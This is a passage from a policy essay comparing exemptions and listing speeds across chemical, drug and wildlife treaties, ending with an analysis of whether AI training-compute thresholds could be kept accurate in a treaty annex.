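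| A measurable boundary | Long-chain acids: 9 to 21 carbons | Precursors that "may transform" into a listed acid, when nobody has tested them |
| A test that inspectors can run | Medium-chain paraffins: the producer measures the raw material before adding chlorine | Finished paraffin mixtures, which are slow to analyse; young eels, which need a DNA test |
| A route for removing harmless members | Chemical Weapons Convention: fonofos named as an exception | Fentanyl analogues, when licensing deters the research that would show which are harmless |
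| Legal certainty | CITES: the whole orchid family | Indicative PFAS lists that overlap and whose status China's member questioned; registry numbers that cover several products |

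## How do treaty lists make room for legitimate uses?

Class listings cover useful things along with dangerous ones, and individually listed items often have legitimate uses too. Hospitals need morphine, and defence laboratories need a little nerve agent to test gas masks. Treaties allow such uses mainly by capping quantities, setting a deadline, licensing the supply, or exempting specimens because of where they came from. Exemptions need to be strict enough to stop the trade that the treaty was meant to end, but practical enough that people can still get the things it was not meant to deny them.

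### Four designs, and who polices them

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows Schedule 1 chemicals only for permitted purposes. Because anyone can claim such a purpose, it also sets limits. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Reactors at its one small production plant may not exceed 100 litres each. The separate site for protective work may make up to 10 kilograms a year, and so may each research or medical site. A state does not have to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year, unless the work is for protection.

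The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes. That limit makes sense against armies, since members have declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them, but it doesn't help against a poisoner, who needs less than a gram. Schedules 2 and 3 don't limit quantities, but a state must declare any plant that exceeds a set amount, such as 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical. Inspectors check the records and equipment at declared sites.

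The Stockholm Convention limits exempted uses mainly by time. A party that wants a "specific exemption" registers for it with the secretariat, and other parties can see the registrations. A registration expires five years after the listing takes effect unless the COP sets a different date or grants an extension of up to five years. Once no party is registered for an exemption, it closes to new registrations. The "acceptable purposes" in Annex B, such as spraying DDT against malaria mosquitoes, last until the COP removes them.

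National regulators do much of the checking. In February 2026, South Africa gave companies 30 days to apply for exemptions for three industrial chemicals. Applicants had to say why they were not using safer alternatives and provide evidence, according to the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions* (2026). The department would then decide what to register.

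The 1961 drug convention controls medical opioids by planning the supply. Each government estimates how much of each drug its patients will need in the coming year and sends the figures to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 experts. A country's total imports and manufacture must stay within its estimate. If it estimated 100 kilograms of morphine and has already imported 80, it can import or manufacture only 20 more, unless it files a higher estimate. Every shipment between countries needs permits from both governments. If a country goes over its estimate, the INCB can notify exporting countries, which must then stop further sales to it except for urgent treatment.

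Under CITES, the rules for trading a specimen depend partly on its origin. The parties treat an Appendix I animal bred in captivity for trade as an Appendix II specimen, so the breeder can sell it commercially. The breeding operation must be on the secretariat's register, and its breeding stock must generally be able to produce a second generation in captivity. Specimens acquired before the treaty covered the species need only a certificate to that effect.

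A snake's origin is hard to verify because a wild-caught snake looks much like a captive-bred one. Jessica Lyons and Daniel Natusch, who surveyed traders in Indonesia, estimated in 2011 that at least 80% of the green pythons the country exported each year as captive-bred had been caught in the wild.

| Design | What limits the use | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test with ceilings (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Purpose, quantity, number of sites | OPCW inspectors | Tiny amounts can still kill |
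| Specific exemptions (Stockholm) | A deadline and a named use | National regulators; the COP reviews the register | Parties can add uses or extend deadlines |
| Acceptable purposes (Stockholm) | A named use | The COP, by periodic review | No end date |
| Licensed supply (1961 drug convention) | Each country's yearly estimate | INCB, and permit offices at both ends | Low estimates can leave patients without medicine |
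| Exemption by origin (CITES) | Captive breeding or date of acquisition | The exporting country's Management Authority | False claims about origin |

### Chlorpyrifos: from seven uses to 22

On 2 May 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention listed chlorpyrifos in Annex A. The review committee had recommended exempting seven uses, but the conference adopted 22 exemptions. The table compares the committee's advice with the text that the United Nations circulated. The advice is as reported in Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*.

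| Use | Committee | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | Planthoppers, stemborers, leaf rollers | The same |
| Citrus | Scale insects | The same |
| Peanuts | Grubs | The same |
| Sugar cane | Beetles | Beetles, termites, a white grub and two borers |
| Locusts, cattle ticks, and borers and termites in building foundations | Yes | Yes |
| Leaf-cutting ants | No | Yes, in farming only |
| Barley, cabbage, cacao, chickpea, cotton, eggplant, maize, onion, pineapple, rapeseed, sorghum, soya, teff, wheat | No | Yes, against named pests |

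The total of 22 understates the change because it counts each crop once, no matter how many pests are listed for it. If each pest on each crop is counted separately, the committee accepted six combinations and the conference accepted nearly 60, including ten for soya.

India's pesticide manufacturers claim much of the credit. Their association, with government support, had opposed the listing since the EU proposed it in 2021, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*. The association defended the use of chlorpyrifos on nine crops, all of which are now in the annex, and said that India's stand had encouraged other countries to propose crops of their own. Russia asked for rapeseed and Costa Rica for pineapple, Down To Earth reported. Uruguay asked for maize, according to Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025).

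Early in the talks on chlorpyrifos, the parties agreed that they did not want a general exemption for farming. They then narrowed the requests to particular pests on particular crops, the format they had used for endosulfan in 2011. This format makes the exemptions easier to enforce in principle, although an inspector who finds chlorpyrifos on a maize farm can hardly tell which insect it was for.

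The listing takes effect for most parties on 16 December 2026, so the exemptions should end in December 2031 unless the COP extends them. India is bound only if it ratifies the change, so it could have kept using chlorpyrifos without an exemption. It probably still benefits from the exemptions, since its manufacturers can keep selling to customers in countries that are bound.

The manufacturers' association called the result fair. It said that each spraying of chlorpyrifos cost $2.40 to $12 per hectare, against $7 to $72 for most alternatives. It also said that India had no registered alternative for termites in wheat, cutworms in chickpeas or root grubs in onions. The cost gap matters to a poor farmer. The registration argument is weaker, because Indian regulators could approve alternatives within five years.

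Health and environmental groups welcomed the listing but were angry about the exemptions. The Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network had wanted no exemptions. It cited strong evidence that exposure before birth harms brain development, and said that at least 44 countries had already banned the pesticide. The UN human rights office also raised concerns about the number of exemptions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 May 2025* (2025).

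Their best complaint is that most of the uses added in Geneva did not go through the committee's review of substitutes. An observer asked why companies would go to the committee if they could get what they wanted from the COP without scientific scrutiny. But the committee may share some of the blame. Its member from Cameroon said that countries had presented some of these exemptions, with evidence, at its 2024 meeting, and that the committee had not taken them into account (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025)).

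No country has to use the exemptions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 30.6.2026 amending Regulation (EU) 2019/1021* (2026) put chlorpyrifos on the EU's own list with no exemptions because the EU does not approve it for any pesticide use. South Africa has banned it too. The additions therefore mainly affect people in countries that still spray it.

### Reopening UV-328 for aircraft

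The same conference was the first to add an exemption to a listing that was already in force. When the review committee examined UV-328, the plastic additive, the airline industry wrongly assured it that manufacturers were already moving to alternatives in sealing tapes and adhesives. After the parties listed UV-328 in 2023, it turned up in these products, which affected nearly 4,000 planes on order for more than 60 countries, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Each plane contained 8 or 9 grams, or about 35 kilograms in total.

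Ethiopia first asked for an exemption on 25 October 2024, according to ChemRadar's *Ethiopia Proposes Amendment to Annex A of Stockholm Convention*. The ban took effect four months later, before the COP could consider the request, and countries waiting for new planes risked breaking the ban. The United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025) records six parties that opted out of the listing: Ethiopia, the EU, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Kingdom. Two days before the deadline, the EU gave notice that it was "currently unable to accept" the listing. Aircraft may not explain every case, since the United Kingdom opted out of all three listings adopted in 2023.

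IPEN (2025) argued before the conference that the exemption was unjustified. In 2020 the EU added UV-328 to its list of chemicals that companies may use only with authorisation, and no company had applied. However, EU authorisation does not cover finished articles made elsewhere, such as imported tape or a whole aircraft, which weakens this evidence. IPEN also objected that the exemption would encourage requests for new uses of old pollutants and discourage companies from developing substitutes.

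Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, made a similar point when Krishnamurthy interviewed her for *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*. She said that if parties could reopen this listing, they could reopen others from past years. She thought airlines' economic interests had played a part, and did not blame Ethiopia alone.

The parties tried to limit the exemption, which covers use but not production and expires at the end of 2030. The COP also asked countries that rely on it to report every year, as far as feasible, on quantities and on progress towards phasing out UV-328. The review committee will assess the reports, though the amendment does not require them. In a separate decision, the COP "strongly urges" parties not to add exemptions this way again. Colombia, which had worried about the precedent, said it was satisfied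 with that. Chile welcomed the outcome as an example of flexibility.

The exemption was probably the right choice. A party that opts out escapes the ban for every use of the chemical, so six opt-outs, including one covering the EU, could do far more harm than the use of 35 kilograms in aircraft. If those parties withdraw their notices, the listing will be stronger. The fear of a precedent is still reasonable, because the COP's appeal does not bind anyone and an industry that gave the committee wrong information still got its exemption. The next COP, in 2027, will be the first chance to see whether anyone else tries the same thing.

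### When controls cut off patients

The drug conventions have the opposite problem. The 1961 convention opens by recognising that the medical use of narcotic drugs "continues to be indispensable for the relief ...", yet in much of the world people die of cancer without morphine.

A commission on pain relief set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported in 2017 that the world distributed about 299 tonnes of opioids a year, measured as morphine, between 2010 and 2013. Low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes, or about 0.03%, and the poorest half of the world's people got about 1%. The commission estimated that meeting the shortfall would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices that rich countries paid, so the drug's cost is a poor explanation for the gap. Rich countries' consumption isn't a good target for every country, since the United States was prescribing far too many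 opioids in those years.

It is less clear how far the treaty is to blame. A government can raise its estimate during the year, so the ceiling should seldom stop a shipment. But governments tend to base estimates on past use, so a country whose doctors rarely prescribe morphine will estimate low and import little. Strict national laws, fear of addiction and a lack of trained staff keep prescribing rare.

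India is the clearest case of a national law reducing medical access to a controlled drug. It grows opium poppies legally and exports opium for other countries' medicines. In 1985 it adopted a narcotics law with minimum sentences of ten years and a complicated set of state licences. The convention required India to license morphine, but not to make it so risky to handle. Pharmacies and hospitals found it safer not to stock the drug, and India's medical use of morphine fell by more than 90% in the decade or so after the law was adopted. Parliament simplified the licensing in 2014.

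The INCB can have exports to a country stopped when the country obtains too much, but it can only ask the government to do better when there is a shortage. This imbalance is understandable in a treaty written to combat trafficking.

### Do exemptions buy agreement, and do they end?

Supporters say exemptions win over countries that would otherwise block a listing. Chlorpyrifos is the best evidence. India's manufacturers opposed the listing outright, but the parties adopted it by consensus once the exemptions were added. Days later, the Rotterdam Convention's parties failed to list the same chemical. That treaty has no exemptions to offer opponents, but it also gives every party a veto, so its failure to list chlorpyrifos is only limited evidence that exemptions make the difference.

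Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins followed a similar course. Delegates asked for so many exemptions that the talks ran well into the second week. The final list of exemptions includes conveyor belts in coal mines, cables in medical devices and paint for ammunition. At the close, the EU asked other parties not to bypass the review committee again, although one observer recalled that the EU had itself sought defence exemptions for these chemicals.

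Other listings fit the claim less well. In 2022 the parties listed PFHxS with no exemptions, and only Japan stayed out, apart from the countries that must ratify each change, according to the United Nations' *Entry into Force of an Amendment to Annex A* (2023). The 2015 listing of pentachlorophenol had an exemption for utility poles but still went to a vote. The 2023 listing of UV-328 had several exemptions, but six parties still stayed out. Exemptions seem to help most when a chemical still has many paying users, and then only if the exemptions cover the right uses.

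Until 2025, exemptions had a fairly good record of expiring. The Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention noted that by May 2009, five years after the convention took effect, no party was still registered for the Annex A exemptions for aldrin, chlordane, dieldrin, heptachlor, hexachlorobenzene or mirex, so those exemptions closed permanently. The exemptions for PFOS in carpets, leather, textiles, packaging, coatings, rubber and plastics later closed in the same way, according to a treaty text published by the UK government (2024). Some of these uses may have been declining anyway, so their end can't be attributed entirely to the deadline.

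South Korea then became the first country to have a registered exemption extended. It had decided to replace its firefighting foams containing PFOS and PFOA but had not finished, so it asked for five more years to use them and got four, until June 2030. Delegates asked whether the extension could cover PFOA alone, but some companies had refilled old systems without cleaning out the PFOS. An Australian firefighters' union, which had pleaded with the parties to refuse the extension, said it was "disheartened".

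DDT, which has no deadline, is still in use more than 20 years after the convention took effect. In 2025 several African countries said they could not yet do without it against malaria, and the COP agreed that the need continues in a few settings. A fixed date could have cost lives where nothing else worked as well, so the continued use is not necessarily a failure.

The newest exemptions run much longer than five years. Those for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins allow their use in some metalworking fluids until 2036 and in many spare parts until 2041. The exemption for paint used to repair space and defence equipment can last as long as the equipment does, and the COP need not review it until 2041.

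## How quickly can a list respond to a new hazard?

A CITES listing can take effect about eight months after a country proposes it, if the proposal is well timed. The Stockholm Convention's parties agreed in 2025 to list the insecticide chlorpyrifos, and that listing will take effect more than five and a half years after it was proposed. New drugs last less than two years on average in a national market, much less time than the chlorpyrifos listing will have taken. Several treaties have a faster procedure for emergencies, but governments have hardly used some of these procedures.

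### Where the months go

Times in the table run from the formal proposal. For chlorpyrifos, the starting point is the EU's decision to submit a proposal, recorded in EU Monitor's *Decision 2021/592* (2021). For the shark, it is the deadline for proposals in CITES's *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025). For the opioid, a nitazene, it is the last day of the WHO experts' review, which UNODC gives as 22 October 2025.

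| Listing | Proposal | Decision | Legal force | Proposal to decision | Decision to force | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents, Chemical Weapons Convention | 16 October 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 7 June 2020 | 13 months | 6 months | Wait for the yearly conference after Russia objected (over 7 months) |
| Chlorpyrifos, Stockholm Convention | 7 April 2021 | 2 May 2025 | 16 December 2026 | 49 months | 19 months | Committee review (32 months) |
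| N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, 1961 drug convention | 22 October 2025 | March 2026 | 29 May 2026 | Under 5 months | 11 weeks | Wait for the Commission's March session |
| Oceanic whitetip shark, CITES Appendix I | 27 June 2025 | By 5 December 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 5 months | 3 months | Notice before the meeting (150 days) |

The Stockholm Convention's review committee first considered chlorpyrifos in January 2022, according to Chemycal's *7th meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, and finished in September 2024. Some of the later delay was clerical, because the year that parties have to opt out starts only when the United Nations notifies them. It sent that notice on 16 December 2025, more than seven months after the decision to list the chemical. Notice of the three May 2023 listings seems to have taken about nine months, since the United Nations gives 26 February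 2025 as the date they entered into force.

Translation into six languages may explain part of the gap. But the Rotterdam Convention's parties met at the same conference in 2025, and the notice of their two new listings, also in six languages, went out on 10 July. Those listings bound every party from 22 October (United Nations, 2025). The opt-out year was designed to protect governments, but the seven-month wait for notification was not a deliberate choice.

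CITES can list a species quickly only if the proposal arrives on time. The parties meet about every three years, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026), so a government that missed the June 2025 deadline must wait for the 2028 conference. The parties can also choose to delay a listing, as they did for four water frogs, the school shark and one sea cucumber, whose listings they put off by 18 months, to June 2027.

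National law can change later or earlier than the treaty does. The United States required the new CITES paperwork from 5 March 2026, but the EU's matching regulation took effect only on 29 June, according to the German regional authority Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt (*Neue CITES-Handelsvorschriften ab dem 29. Juni 2026 in Kraft*, 2026). The Dutch government agency RVO had told traders that it expected the change in mid-May (*CoP20 species changes*, 2026). For chlorpyrifos, the European Commission adopted its rule on 30 June 2026, more than five months before the treaty listing takes effect.

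Laboratories first reported the opioid N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene in 2023, according to UNODC, long before the formal process that took about seven months from review to legal force. That process still seems to be the quickest case. Laboratories had reported two other drugs listed at the same session even earlier, N-desethyl etonitazene in 2021 and the cannabinoid MDMB-FUBINACA in 2015. The delay for MDMB-FUBINACA is less worrying because the drug stayed rare until 2024, when detections rose from 5 a year to 18. For all three drugs, the longest wait came before the formal procedure began, so a faster vote would not have shortened it.

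### Shortcuts in the treaties

The next table sets out the faster routes. The last row is a national power that governments can use while the treaty procedure runs.

| Route | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | What happens at the end | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional control, 1961 drug convention | Notification of a substance not yet in Schedule I or II | Commission on Narcotic Drugs, by simple majority | Until the Commission decides on WHO's advice | The drug is listed or the controls stop | Little sign of any in recent decades |
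| Provisional control, 1971 drug convention | Notification suggesting that a substance belongs in Schedule I or II | Each party for itself | Up to each party | A listing, if adopted, replaces it | Britain asked for it in 2014 |
| CITES Appendix III | A country protects a species at home and wants help with trade | That country alone | No limit | The country withdraws the species, or the parties move it to another appendix | Regular |
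| CITES postal vote | Objection to a proposal made between conferences | Two thirds of the votes cast, if half the parties take part | Permanent | If too few parties vote, the next conference decides | Rare |
| Emergency measure, South Pacific fisheries body | Serious threat from fishing, or a disaster that harms a stock | The commission, between meetings if necessary | Until the next meeting | The commission reconsiders it | No well-known case |
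| Temporary scheduling, United States | Imminent hazard to public safety | Attorney General, through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Two years, plus one if permanent listing is under way | It lapses unless the drug is permanently listed | Dozens of drugs, mostly since 2011 |

On paper, the 1961 convention has the strongest of the treaty powers. The Commission can order every party to apply Schedule I controls to a new drug before WHO has given its advice, and parties cannot appeal the order to the Economic and Social Council as they could an ordinary listing. Some countries prepared for such orders. For example, the Australian Government's *Narcotic Drugs Act 1967* lets regulations put such provisional decisions into effect.

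The Transnational Institute's *Scheduling in the international drug control system* describes provisional measures under both drug conventions as available "in theory", even though many governments found ordinary scheduling "too slow and too cumbersome". The timetable may be one reason, because the Commission meets in March and December and a provisional vote would often save only a few months unless it was taken between sessions. Members may also hesitate to impose the full controls on every country without WHO's recommendation, which an ordinary listing requires.

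The 1971 convention only requires parties to examine the possibility of provisional control. Britain used this provision in January 2014 for mephedrone, a stimulant. In a speech recorded by CND Blog (2015), its delegate said Britain wanted to use the drug as a "pathfinder" to show how the international system could deal with new substances. The Commission voted on the listing in March 2015, 14 months after the request. Mephedrone was a poor test of speed, since Britain had already banned it in 2010. The request also had little legal effect, because any party could already control mephedrone under its own law.

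The shortcut governments use in practice is CITES's Appendix III, where an entry takes effect 90 days after the secretariat tells the other parties. Two sets of entries from February 2023 took effect that May, according to the UK Government's *Amendments to the Appendices* (2024). The protection is weak, however, because exports from the country that made the entry need its permit, but exports from anywhere else need only a certificate of origin. A smuggler may therefore be able to take an animal across a border and claim it came from the neighbouring country.

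An Appendix III entry can be a first step towards a stronger listing. RVO's *Overview amendments Appendices and annotations* (2026) shows that the parties moved the striped hyena from Appendix III to Appendix II in 2025. An Appendix III entry doesn't help a species whose own government doesn't restrict the trade, since only a country that already does can make the entry.

Parties could in principle use the postal procedure to list a species without the three-year wait for a conference. For a land species, parties have 60 days to comment and another 30 to object. If nobody objects, the listing takes effect 90 days later, so the procedure takes about six months plus the secretariat's handling time. An objection leads to a postal vote, which adds 60 days. The vote counts only if at least half the parties reply, which now means 93 of 185.

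A vote by letter needs replies from enough governments, which is hard to achieve when the proposal concerns an unfamiliar frog. Even at the Samarkand conference, where delegates were already in the room, only about 140 of them voted on contested proposals. One objector can therefore force a vote by letter that fails because too few governments reply. Every change to Appendices I and II in the UK Government's list, which covers 2013 to 2022, came from a conference.

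### Emergencies at sea

A fishing fleet can do a lot of damage between a treaty body's annual meetings. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which covers stocks that cross boundaries or migrate long distances, requires states to adopt emergency measures when fishing seriously threatens a stock or a natural event has harmed it. The measures must be temporary and based on the best scientific evidence available.

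The South Pacific fisheries convention lets its commission adopt emergency measures between meetings. A member cannot use the ordinary objection procedure against such a measure, although it can start a formal dispute. Without that restriction, the country with the largest fleet could opt out of a closure that its own fishing had made necessary. But members still have to agree that there is an emergency, and the countries with the most to lose from a closure take part in that decision.

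The EU avoids this difficulty in its own waters by letting the European Commission impose emergency measures for up to six months and extend them for six more. In July 2019 the Commission closed most fishing for eastern Baltic cod until the end of the year because scientists had found the stock in very poor condition. Fisheries ministers then kept targeted fishing closed in 2020 through the ordinary annual quotas. The emergency power gave ministers time to make a normal decision, which is probably its best use. But it depends on member states having given authority to a common institution, and few treaty bodies have one like it.

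### Temporary scheduling in the United States

Congress created temporary scheduling in 1984, which lets the DEA place a drug in the strictest US schedule after publishing a notice and waiting at least 30 days. The DEA considers three of the eight factors for a permanent listing: the pattern of abuse, how widespread the abuse is, and the risk to public health. It does not need the scientific and medical evaluation that the health department normally provides.

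In June 2020 the DEA gave notice that it would temporarily control isotonitazene, a nitazene opioid, and its order took effect in August. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to list the drug in April 2021, about eight months after the US order took effect. The US order could not stop a supplier abroad from selling to buyers in other countries. The two measures work well together because US law requires the government to control any drug that the 1961 convention lists, so a UN listing can give a temporary order a permanent legal basis.

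Acting on thin evidence risks banning useful substances. In August 2016 the DEA announced a temporary ban on two compounds in kratom, a Southeast Asian leaf that some people take for pain or to get off opioids. Users, researchers and members of Congress protested, and the agency withdrew the notice in October. The notice period gave people time to object, as intended. But kratom already had a large and organised following, whereas a newly invented molecule has no such group to defend it, even if it might turn out to be a useful medicine.

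Expiry dates have not always forced a review. The DEA's 2018 order on the fentanyl class was due to expire after two years, or three with the extension, but Congress prolonged it by statute several times before making it permanent. Legislators voted each time, but they were mostly deciding whether to keep the whole class under control, and few politicians want to be accused of legalising fentanyl. The deadline did little to separate the dangerous members of the class from the harmless ones.

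A short deadline helps only if someone has to justify renewal with new evidence. Appendix III has no deadline, so an entry can outlast the problem that prompted it. The South Pacific rule is better because the commission must reconsider the measure at its next meeting. One proposed AI treaty would limit an emergency power to thirty days.

### New drugs as the test

By 6 August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances to the UN's early warning system, according to UNODC (2026). Laboratories first reported 110 of them in 2025 or 2026. The total was 1,444 in March, when the Commission listed three substances, according to UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026).

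In December 2025, a speaker told the Commission that it had brought 89 such substances under control on WHO's advice (CND Blog, 2025). The three from March 2026 bring the total to 92, about 6% of the substances reported.

The schedules are far behind by that count, which is a harsh test because many of the 1,525 substances disappeared before any committee could have met. Spending two years reviewing a drug that nobody sells any more would make little sense. WHO and the Commission concentrate on substances that are harmful and persistent, so the schedules could cover a small share of the substances and still cover much of the danger.

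The same speaker said that scheduling had helped slow the rise in new drugs. The figures support this only weakly. First-time reports fell to a ten-year low in 2022 but have since risen, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) raised the 2024 figure from 101 to 118, presumably because some reports arrived late. Nobody knows how many new drugs would have appeared without the schedules.

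A fairer test is whether a dangerous drug is listed before it spreads, and the schedules still do poorly on that test. By June 2026, just after their listings took effect, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene had been found in 11 countries and N-desethyl etonitazene in 10. Protodesnitazene, a synthetic opioid first reported in 2025 or 2026, has reached nine countries on five continents. If listing it takes as long as listing N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene did, the listing will take effect in 2028 or 2029.

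## Could a training compute threshold be kept in a treaty annex?

A training compute threshold would be easy to write into an annex but hard to keep accurate, because the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls several-fold a year. A correct threshold would soon be wrong even if nobody tried to evade it. The properties of an eel or a nitazene, by contrast, don't change between conferences.

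### Why compute suits a list

Before training an AI model, a developer knows roughly how many operations the training will take, but nobody can measure what the model can do until it has been trained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, chose compute as the measure in its draft treaty largely for this reason. A dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

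*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer would know one to three weeks before the main training begins that a model will exceed a threshold. Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run uses, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips (Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B), and inspectors can count chips and hours without learning a company's methods.

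There are two ways to calculate training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, usually 20% to 60%. The second multiplies the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion parameters × about 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

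The two methods give results that differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so an annex would have to specify which method to use. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting both results and taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

### What the entry would have to define

Defining "training" is harder than picking a number. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, they use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to reason, write code or follow instructions. The EU's AI Act counts all activities "intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment", which leaves many cases unclear.

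A model's measured training compute can depend heavily on which operations are counted. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each practice move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would therefore count any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. They would not count computation used to make a dataset that other developers could reuse.

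That exclusion creates a loophole for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The large model's operations count towards the small model's total if it supplies its probabilities for each token during training, but not if it writes a million worked answers that anyone could reuse, although the small model may learn much the same things from them. If the large model belongs to another company, the developer has no way to measure its operations.

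The study would also let developers exclude techniques from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the total compute, unless a regulator asks about them. This looks too generous, because the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the stage that gave the model its reasoning ability.

Number formats also affect how a FLOP limit applies. A chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer using the shorter format would reach a FLOP limit in about half the time on the same chips. A rule that mentions only floating-point operations would miss training done in whole-number arithmetic.

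Training compute is also hard to count when models are reused. Developers sometimes merge two separately trained models, which adds up their compute but not their abilities. Others keep updating one model for years, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new model with a new count. Which models escape the rule therefore depends on the counting method, as it does for paraffins and their average chlorine content.

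### The numbers proposed so far

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would have set a single global cap on training compute and banned AI systems above it. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional" treaty that would instead use a compute threshold to trigger audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

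The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It sets out several thresholds, which could be changed once the agreement was in effect. The table lists them beside two thresholds that are already law.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
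| 10²² | MIRI draft | Developers must declare the training, get approval first and accept monitoring |
| 10²³, post-training only | MIRI draft | Banned |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Banned |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk, which brings duties on testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Developers have duties on safety and transparency |

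MIRI's ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the compute used to train models of its time. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute. If a fifth of R1's compute went to post-training, that stage used about eight times MIRI's separate limit for post-training.

People could keep using models that predate the agreement and post-train them up to that limit. The draft also invites exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. MIRI justifies the low numbers on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

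A low threshold is harder to police. MIRI itself says that 100,000 chips training a model at 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips training one at 10²⁴. The draft calls for monitoring clusters of 16 or more Nvidia H100 chips, although MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably find clusters that small. A cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which might give inspectors time to find it.

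The EU's compute threshold is the closest thing in practice to an annex entry. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This power works somewhat like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a model outside the automatic category may still be dangerous.

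Erben and colleagues proposed a framework for adjusting the EU's compute threshold, with reviews twice a year that would consider how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, while regulators' limited capacity and society's growing ability to cope with a once-risky capability are reasons to raise it. In 2025 they recommended raising it to 10²⁶, because they thought compute thresholds worked best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

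### How far the number would drift

MIRI cites an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer needs only 1/*r*ᵗ of the original amount after *t* years. The table applies this formula to treaty procedures of different lengths.

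| Time from proposal to legal force | Comparable listing | Fall at 3-fold a year | Fall at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Oceanic whitetip shark, CITES | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| 20 months | Novichok agents, Chemical Weapons Convention | 6-fold | 20-fold |
| 5 years | Slightly faster than chlorpyrifos, Stockholm Convention | 243-fold | 7,776-fold |

Suppose a treaty body proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and takes five years to bring it into force. By then, developers could stay under the limit and train a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the ban was proposed, or 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the faster rate. The 1.4-fold difference between the two ways of counting is small compared with these errors.

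The five-year figures are illustrations more than forecasts, since nobody knows whether either rate will last that long. Efficiency gains may also be smaller in small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency 4-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10²⁰. A low threshold might therefore drift more slowly than the table implies. But a 20-month procedure is uncomfortably slow even at the slower rate, and a treaty with an opt-out year would be even slower.

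MIRI's draft tries to stop compute thresholds from going out of date so quickly by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including research on better algorithms. It would probably also restrict monitored training to methods that existed before the agreement. If that worked, the thresholds could stay accurate for much longer, but finding out what a researcher has been working on is far harder than counting chips.

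### Fixed, indexed or relative

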